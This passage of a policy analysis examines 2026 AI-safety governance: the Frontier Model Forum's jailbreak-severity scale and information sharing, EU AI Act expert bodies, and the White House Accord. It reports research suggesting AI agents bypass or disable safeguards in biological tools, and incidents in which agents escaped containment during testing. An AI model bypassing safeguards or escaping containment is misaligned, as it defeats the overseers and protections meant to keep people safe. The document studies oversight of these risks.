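Some experts suggested that companies disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the results behind it should contain little that would help an attacker, and outsiders have a strong interest in checking it. The Forum recorded this view but did not make it a rule. It calls its recommendations "general rather than absolute", so a company that discloses less does not violate them.

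### AI agents and biological tools

The Forum published its latest biological brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, on 31 July 2026. Biological tools are specialised programs that, for example, predict the effect of a genetic change or help design a protein. Many are hard to use without training, but an AI agent, which can plan a task and operate other software, could run several of them for someone who understands none of them.

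Experts whom the Forum consulted saw two dangers in this combination. Agents could make misuse easier for people with little training by choosing tools, preparing the inputs and explaining the results. They could also help skilled people design something more harmful than they could alone. Testing the model or the tool alone might miss both dangers, so the Forum wants developers to test them together.

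The Forum cites recent experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into a biological tool. It therefore recommends spreading safeguards across the model, the software that runs the agent, the tools and the systems they operate on. It also wants monitoring to follow an agent's actions over many steps, since each request may look harmless on its own. Screening DNA orders remains important as a later barrier.

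This advice is useful for an engineer deciding where to look for problems, but it contains few requirements that anyone could check. Safeguards for higher-risk work "could include" access limits, logging and human review. Developers "should at a minimum consider" how mature a tool is and how the AI system behaves, which a company could do just by discussing both at a meeting.

The soft wording is defensible because the subject is new, good tests for agents barely exist, and a precise threshold chosen in 2026 might soon look arbitrary. The Forum also labels the brief preliminary. The wording will be harder to defend if it stays the same once better tests are available.

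### Rating jailbreaks

By early November 2026 the Forum had released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a scale for comparing jailbreaks that defeat a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test the scale on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

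A jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of four components.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Gives roughly the abilities of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
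| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating, from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result.

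A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to look for flaws in one family of industrial control software. The model does this better than any other tool the attacker could get, but worse than it would without safeguards, so capability gain might score 2. The jailbreak works only for closely related tasks, which suggests a 1 for scope. Someone with moderate skill can use it with occasional corrections, so deployment scores 2. Finding it took weeks of costly work, so discovery scores 1. Severity (capability gain plus scope) is 3, likelihood (deployment plus discovery) is 3, and the total is 6 out of 12. If someone posts the method online, discovery rises to 3 and the total to 8, although the jailbreak itself is unchanged.

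Suppose another jailbreak is easy to find, easy to use and works for many kinds of attack, but gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from free tools. It would score 0, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. A simple sum would wrongly rank it as more urgent than the jailbreak for control software. The limit set by capability gain prevents this. A company should still deal with such a jailbreak, but under its ordinary policies.

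Because the ratings compare jailbreaks with existing tools, they will also drift as freely available models improve. A jailbreak that scores 2 today might score 0 in two years, even if attackers can do more damage with it by then. Such ratings are reasonable for deciding which repair will make the most difference, but they would be misleading as a measure of how dangerous AI has become, since every rating could fall while the total danger rose.

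The drift also gives companies some room for self-serving judgements. A developer rating a jailbreak of its own model can lower the score by arguing that a competitor's model offers the same help. The Forum could find out how much this matters by having several companies rate the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. The DNA suppliers' attempt to build a common test set suggests that even honest experts would disagree about some jailbreaks.

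In July 2026, when Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model available again after withdrawing it, the company published an early draft of a severity scale it had been developing with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's scale "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. Such help wouldn't be improper, since somebody has to write a first draft, but other companies and independent researchers should use the comment period to check whether the scale suits one developer's products better than the rest.

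A common scale also doesn't give anyone a place to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the flaws they find. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so a missed report may leave a model needlessly exposed. The scale doesn't cover biology either, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a pathogen would have no rating.

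### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes some earlier, smaller steps, in which the Forum alerted researchers at other members when Anthropic published jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats. The agreement covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still listed in 2026:

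- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, with information about who is responsible
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

A simple model shows how much sharing warnings could help. Suppose one jailbreak works on all six companies' models, and each company working alone would take 30 days on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. The fastest company would find it after about 5 days on average, but the slowest would take more than 70. An attacker needs only one vulnerable model, so the danger would last until the slowest company found and fixed the jailbreak. If the fastest company warned the others immediately, all six could start repairs after about 5 days. A company outside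 the Forum would still take 30 days on average, and attackers could use its model in the meantime.

The company that gives the warning uses its own resources to find the problem, while its competitors benefit without having to find it themselves. But with only six members, each can see who contributes, and they may stop sharing with a company that never shares.

So far, only the six companies receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models, planning for incidents and research on safety. A member can't use a competitor's warning to build a better product. The nine uses don't include telling customers, regulators or the public about another member's problem, although the full agreement may provide for that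 elsewhere. The Forum says it is still exploring how to share information with governments, and it wants to include other frontier developers.

The Frontier Model Forum has published two favourable assessments of the first year. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the Forum had used the channel to develop test data and advice on handling requests that could serve either research or an attack. In May the Forum called the results "promising" and said they had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

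Neither assessment includes figures. The Forum hasn't said how many warnings members sent, whether all six contributed, how quickly recipients acted or how many weaknesses they repaired. Totals for the year would not help an attacker, so the risk of misuse doesn't explain why the Forum left them out. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of how the agreement is used as unclear, and the two assessments have clarified only some of them.

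Both also came out before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show whether the channel helped in those cases. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 offers only a hint. Anthropic developed its severity scale with its Glasswing partners, which suggests that it didn't see the Forum as the only place for such work. It may still have warned the other members privately. To judge the channel, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic discovered the problem, when it told the other members and whether any of them found the same weakness in their own models. The Forum could publish those dates after the companies had fixed their models.

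The Forum keeps this exchange separate from compulsory reporting to the authorities. Its slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. In its May brief, the Forum warned lawmakers against rules that would legally require companies to report a problem because they had told a competitor about it, arguing that companies would then share less.

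INPO defends its secrecy in much the same way. The argument works best for near misses and early signs of trouble. A company that has told its competitors about a serious incident should still have to report it, and the Forum agrees that companies can both report incidents and share information with each other.

### Whether anyone checks the members

The Forum asks applicants for evidence of their safety processes, but it hasn't described any checks after they join. There's no sign of visiting teams or ratings like INPO's. There's also no public example of a Forum text that forced a member to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. The improvements that the Forum credits to information sharing may be real, but members made them voluntarily.

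A member can evidently weaken a central safety promise and remain in the Forum. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported at the time. Anthropic was still a member in June, and it hadn't clearly broken the Forum's rules, which call only for reviews that may delay a release. In July, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

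More broadly, the Institute complains that company frameworks have "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. It also found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. xAI did so without being a Forum member, so membership can't fully explain the change.

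In the terms used for the chemical industry, the chance of detection *q* and the sanction *F* are both close to zero, so the Forum can count on members to follow only the advice that is in their own interest. That may still include much of its advice, since no developer wants its model stolen, but it's less likely to include safeguards that delay a profitable release.

Commercial interest may also affect which subjects the Forum takes a firm position on. One of its recurring concerns is adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a more powerful one without permission. This is a real danger because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, but distillation also lets competitors take the members' most valuable product. Meserole told Congress that no effort to protect American infrastructure would be effective unless it also dealt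 with distillation. The brief on biological tools makes no claim as categorical, and members would have to pay for the precautions it recommends.

Some members apparently want a stronger body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a separate standards organisation by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Meserole's case to Congress

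In his June testimony, Meserole said he had joined the Forum because officials and the public would need trusted channels for learning what AI companies knew about their models. He promised to inform the debate without advocating specific policies, and he didn't discuss audits or penalties.

He then advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than build new ones, because organisations that already trust each other can act faster. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to agencies. This is policy advice that would benefit the Forum's members, though it may not count as lobbying.

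Part of the advice was also badly timed. The existing channels he mentioned included the councils through which critical infrastructure operators deal with the government. DHS had closed CIPAC, the legal framework for their joint meetings, and there was no replacement until four weeks after he spoke.

He mainly argued that recent models' ability to carry out cyberattacks shouldn't have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent in early 2026. Leading models scored around 80 per cent at that point, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93 per cent. SWE-bench is weak support for his point, since OpenAI had said in February that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. His more relevant evidence was that AI systems had been finding growing numbers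 of previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

If he is right, the companies could see these abilities coming well before officials did. Meserole acknowledged that policymakers had known too little about the trend and called their surprise a wake-up call. But the Forum had existed for almost three years by then, and its founding mandate included sharing information with governments as well as among companies. It set up a channel for sharing information among the companies first, and in May 2026 it was still exploring one with governments.

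## Separate EU bodies for companies and independent experts

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

The Act gives the Commission two groups of outside advisers. Companies may sit on the advisory forum alongside charities and universities, but nobody who works for an AI provider may sit on the scientific panel. The Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

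| | Advisory forum | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 174 members, plus five permanent ones | 60 members |
| Who may sit | Companies, civil society, universities | Experts independent of AI providers |
| Who appoints | The Commission | The Commission, after an open call |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |
| Declarations of interest | Article 67 requires none | Compulsory and public |
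| When it may advise | On request | On request or on its own initiative |
| What the public must get | An annual report | Members' names, CVs and declarations; opinions without trade secrets |

### The advisory forum

Members of the forum openly represent particular interests, so the main safeguard is the balance of the whole group. The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the Commission to balance commercial against non-commercial members, and small firms against larger ones. The American law on advisory committees requires a fair balance of views but doesn't specify which interests to weigh. A body like Homeland Security's AI board, where most members are company chief executives, would be hard to defend under the European rule.

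The European Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations. A group that size can't do detailed work in full session, so it will depend on subgroups. Article 67 doesn't require the subgroups to be balanced too, and a technical subgroup could easily end up with mostly company engineers.

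The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states, asks for them. However, the Commission must consult the forum when it requests a new technical standard or drafts common specifications itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. This requirement may become the forum's main source of influence, because the law presumes that a company following an official European standard complies with the rules the standard covers.

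The forum started late. In an April 2026 letter on Statewatch's website, groups including Access Now and Amnesty International protested about the delay and the limited transparency. Members first met on 19 June. At their second meeting, on 16 November, they adopted rules of procedure and elected a co-chair from each side, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group CDT Europe and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics firm. The AI Office asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, and only agents have much to do with catastrophic misuse. The forum will have to divide its time between catastrophic misuse and everything else in the Act.

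### The scientific panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes.

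The ban covers only current employment, so Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, can be members. This is sensible, because the panel needs people who know how such companies operate. Whether members should have contracts with these companies is harder to judge. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. People who run testing organisations have an interest in how much outside testing the Commission demands. They may also worry about losing access to the next model if they give a harsh verdict.

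The panel can question companies without giving them seats. If at least three members request a hearing, the chair may have officials organise one, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A company engineer who testifies has no seat in the panel's later discussion, unlike the non-voting industry member of an FDA committee.

Members are also better protected from officials than American advisers are. The Commission may dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss members at will. But all 60 terms end in mid-2028, so the Commission could replace the whole panel then by not renewing any of them. Officials also run the panel's secretariat and choose who works on each task.

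At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. That leaves 12 places for people from other countries, and the European Commission has filled 11 of them, according to its list of members. The quota helps make the panel acceptable to member states, but it limits recruitment from the United States and Britain, where many AI safety specialists work.

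### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning to the AI Office, and members may prepare one without being asked. The process has six steps.

1. Members suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's extra duties on models with systemic risk. The *EU AI Act* allows an alert on either ground.
2. They write the alert. Under *Article 90*, it must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
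3. A majority of the panel, which means 31 of the 60 members, votes for it.
4. The panel sends it through a secure system, where it can later correct or withdraw the alert.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has the answer.
6. The Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board and uses its powers. It can demand documents, test the model or seek measures to reduce the risk. Three panel members then advise on what to do.

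Getting enough evidence for an alert may be difficult. Suppose a member suspects that a new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and the proof is in the developer's unpublished test results. To obtain them, the member officials have appointed to lead the task needs the support of a third of the panel, and must then persuade the AI Office that the work can't be done without the documents. If the Office agrees and the Commission obtains them, only the lead member and two colleagues may read them. At least 28 of the 31 people who must vote for the alert would rely on what those three could tell them.

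The restriction is reasonable because test results can contain dangerous information as well as trade secrets, and 60 people are more likely to leak them than three. But it also means that the experts can most easily issue an alert when the evidence is already public, which is when the Commission needs one least.

The AI Office must give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. It also isn't clear that the Commission must publish alerts, although it must publish most of the panel's opinions. The Office could at least publish a yearly count of alerts and its reasons for closing them, leaving out dangerous details.

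No alert had become public by late November 2026. This is weak evidence about the panel's willingness to use the procedure, since it had existed for less than six months and the AI Office already knew about that summer's incidents.

The panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel can't compel companies to answer such questions, and neither could the American Cyber Safety Review Board, but the panel advises a regulator that can.

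The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and began planning work on subjects including cyber risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How the code of practice was written

The Act states its duties broadly, so the Commission wanted a code of practice to explain how to meet them. The AI Office began the process in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered severe risks, including how to assess them, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance, and their work became the safety and security chapter.

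The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments after each. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to prove they comply with the law, not a replacement for it.

Model developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that this privileged access had helped large technology companies weaken the code.

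The most disputed change concerned the risks that every signatory must assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that companies should only consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final chapter names four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A legal argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate. The change did little to weaken protection against catastrophic misuse, since weapons and cyberattacks remained compulsory.

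Two other provisions matter more for misuse. The final chapter requires outside evaluators, but a company can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find anyone qualified. A company may also wait until release to send the AI Office its safety report, so customers may be able to use the model before officials see the test results, and a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

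When the code came out, The Future Society, a non-profit then led by Nicolas Moës, complained that American technology companies had weakened it. Moës is now the scientific panel's vice-chair.

If a company objects to a measure and the chairs remove it, it is hard to tell whether the chairs gave in to pressure or learned that the measure wouldn't work. The companies' objections didn't always succeed. The requirement for outside testing survived them, though with exceptions.

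Four of the experts who led the drafting of the code now sit on the panel: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know the code better than almost anyone, but they may be reluctant to tell the AI Office that their own text is inadequate. Like the virologists on NSABB, they have a professional stake, which a ban on company ties doesn't remove.

### Signatories and their taskforce

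Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter.

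Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but rejected the code, while xAI stayed out of the Forum and accepted the code's safety chapter. Meta may have made this choice because nobody checks whether members follow the Forum's guidance, so it places little burden on them, while a regulator can hold a company to the code.

The signatories meet with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. Its fourth meeting dealt with the safety and copyright chapters. Some such forum is necessary because somebody has to decide what a phrase like "similarly safe" means in practice, though EU competition law limits what rivals may agree. Article 67's rule on balancing commercial and civil society members doesn't apply to the taskforce. A lenient interpretation reached there could weaken the code as much as a change to its text would, and fewer people would notice.

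### What enforcement adds to a voluntary code

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The safeguard in the earlier example was worth adopting only if the expected sanction exceeded 15 million. If that figure is in euros, a 1.25 per cent chance of the maximum fine would reach that threshold.

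Actual fines may be much smaller. Edwin Weijdema, of the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

Companies can still decline to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply to them anyway. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while Meta, which hasn't signed, has to find another way. The code is therefore becoming the standard interpretation of the law. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the AI Act obliged developers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them. The Act's articles require testing, but the commitment to use outside evaluators comes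 from the code.

The AI Office sent its first legally binding requests for information at the end of August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Virkkunen said about ten concerned safety and went to developers of the most advanced models, while about 20 concerned copyright (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq reports more than 30 copyright requests, but that may be the total for both groups. Some recipients were Chinese developers that don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

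According to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In early November the Office sent both companies the more detailed questions to which the panel had contributed. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents had done. A legal duty to report can't solve that problem, but the AI Office's anonymous channel for employees and contractors may help when managers don't know about an incident or don't want to report it.

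The Act may not cover some of the incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a gap while only the developer is using a new model.

The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law. If the Commission avoided penalties for fear of retaliation, companies could again treat the code as optional.

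### Influence over the rules

Separation reduces one kind of conflict of interest, because no AI company employee can vote on an alert. The public can also read every panel member's declaration of interests. The panel should need fewer recusals than the Cyber Safety Review Board did in the Microsoft case, because its members have already given up their most direct ties to AI companies.

But the panel helps enforce a code that companies influenced through their own workshops, and the companies still discuss its meaning in the taskforce. If the drafters left out a safeguard, the panel can't restore it, even if the panel is fully independent.

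Companies can also reach the Commission without going through either body. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens's supervisory board, as an unpaid envoy on industrial AI. He is to advise the Commission's president and Virkkunen until March 2027, and critics have raised possible conflicts of interest, according to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*. The two bodies' rules on balance and independence don't apply to him because he sits on neither.

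Companies would have influenced the code under almost any design, because the chairs needed to know what was technically possible. On a single mixed body, they would also have helped judge whether anyone had broken the code. The European arrangement largely prevents this, which is a real advantage.

The Commission could limit the first kind when it revises the code. It could let independent experts attend the developers' workshops, and it could publish the reason for each major change and the names of those who asked for it. The scientific panel could also review the new text before it takes effect, without the four members who helped write the original.

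## The White House Accord and the planned AI standards authority

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. In the autumn of 2026 the leading American AI companies turned to two voluntary schemes. On 29 September six of them and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Meanwhile Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

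### The Accord's four layers

El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mondaq describes.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unexpectedly.
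2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the reports from both and makes sure that managers act on them.

Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The first layer would include running the test and, after release, watching for requests for such help. The internal team would check that the test took place and that engineers fixed any failed safeguards. The auditor would look for weaknesses the team had missed or chosen not to report, and the directors would hear about them even if the chief executive wanted to release the model the next day.

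The auditor judges whether the controls operate as the company intends, so a company could pass its audit while following a policy that allowed a dangerous release. The chemical industry's certification scheme had the same weakness.

Public companies already have controls, internal auditors, outside auditors and board committees for their accounts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, barred audit firms from selling many other services to the same client, and created a board to inspect the auditors. The Accord has the same layers of oversight but lacks those protections. According to Mondaq, it doesn't set auditor qualifications, a test of auditors' independence or audit methods, and companies needn't publish the results.

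The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce shared guidance, but the Frontier Model Forum already brings together four of the six signatories for that purpose, all except Nvidia and xAI.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

The Accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, points out that the text is only 308 words long and relies on the word "should". It also argues that every signatory already had the four layers in some form. If so, a company could honour the Accord with no change except perhaps to how often its directors discuss safety.

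Supporters think consumer law might provide a penalty. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and has done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. But it would have to show that a company had misled its customers about something that mattered to them, which is difficult when the text sets out only what companies "should" do. After a first offence, the company is also usually just ordered to change its practices, and is fined only if it breaks that order.

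The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss carrying out the Accord. SpaceX attended, apparently on behalf of xAI. Channel NewsAsia reports the dates given in the White House's statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
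| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the order is odd, because the auditor is due a month before the standards it will presumably audit against. It may spend its first weeks helping to write those standards, and would then be judging its own work. The wording is also weakest for the board committee, the only layer with authority over the chief executive.

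In the same statement, officials and companies agreed that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, and publishing the details could help an attacker. But the public has to take the word of the companies that made the discoveries and of an administration that wants the industry to grow.

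### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) lists three other members: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

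A charter followed, which Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes from media reports. The charter makes Ferguson, Michael and Kupor vice-chairs, includes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, among the members, and gives the group 120 days to send Trump a report. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, the water supply, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter seems to have come later than the announcement, so the report is probably due after 1 February 2027, which is 120 days from 4 October and the day after the companies' last deadlines.

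The most useful question before the Force is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The FTC can already order companies to hand over information, and AI Central reports that the FTC plans to do so over a series of incidents involving AI agents. But officials have to know what to ask about before they can issue such orders, whereas a standing duty would require companies to report problems unprompted. A recommendation for such a duty would carry some weight because it would come from the head of the intelligence agencies, though Congress would still have to act on it.

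Unlike the Homeland Security AI board of 2024, the Force gives no seats to company executives. It is supposed to consult them, along with consumers, religious organisations and others. The charter lists two people from outside government, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, as external participants. Sacks was Trump's previous AI adviser and left when his time as a special government employee ran out.

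Calling them participants may keep the Force outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally covers groups that include members from outside government. Environmental groups said oil and power executives had effectively joined an energy task force led by Vice-President Dick Cheney, but a federal appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. On that reading, the Force could hear from Sacks, Rice and any number of executives at every meeting without admitting the public or balancing the views it heard.

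The officials also have business backgrounds. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Federal ethics law bars him from decisions that affect his own finances, but it can't remove sympathies he may have formed in his old job. Ferguson, by contrast, has said that the leading companies' safety campaign is a way to keep out competitors, and his agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over how they contain their AI agents and what they disclose about them.

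El Cronista found nothing in the announcement that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord, but by December the Force's members were meeting the signatories and setting dates with them. The Force is therefore the closest thing the Accord has to a supervisor, although it can't punish a company that misses a date.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

The idea for the standards authority came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed an American organisation to examine leading models before companies release them. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would have to pay for talented staff and computing power for large-scale tests. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but stayed on as DeepMind's chair, and said he would spend more time on policy.

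Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from unnamed sources, but OpenAI has confirmed the outline. On 15 September it said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea grew out of Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

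The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites sources who said the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic was therefore already discussing such coordination with its two main rivals when he made the appeal.

On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays further details but has not verified them. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the working group has considered several well-known people as chief executive. The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order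 failed to win enough support within the administration.

According to later reports that Stan also cites, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could give companies a list of auditors to choose from, which the Accord does not provide. However, three of the companies that hire the auditors would also control the body that approves them.

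Nobody has said what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. It's also unclear whether it would run tests itself, as Hassabis proposed, or only write standards for others to follow. The companies don't appear to have announced a launch by early December.

### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress allowed stockbrokers to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The industry founded an association to do this the next year, and in 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. FINRA is a private non-profit company, but four features make it much stronger than an ordinary trade association.

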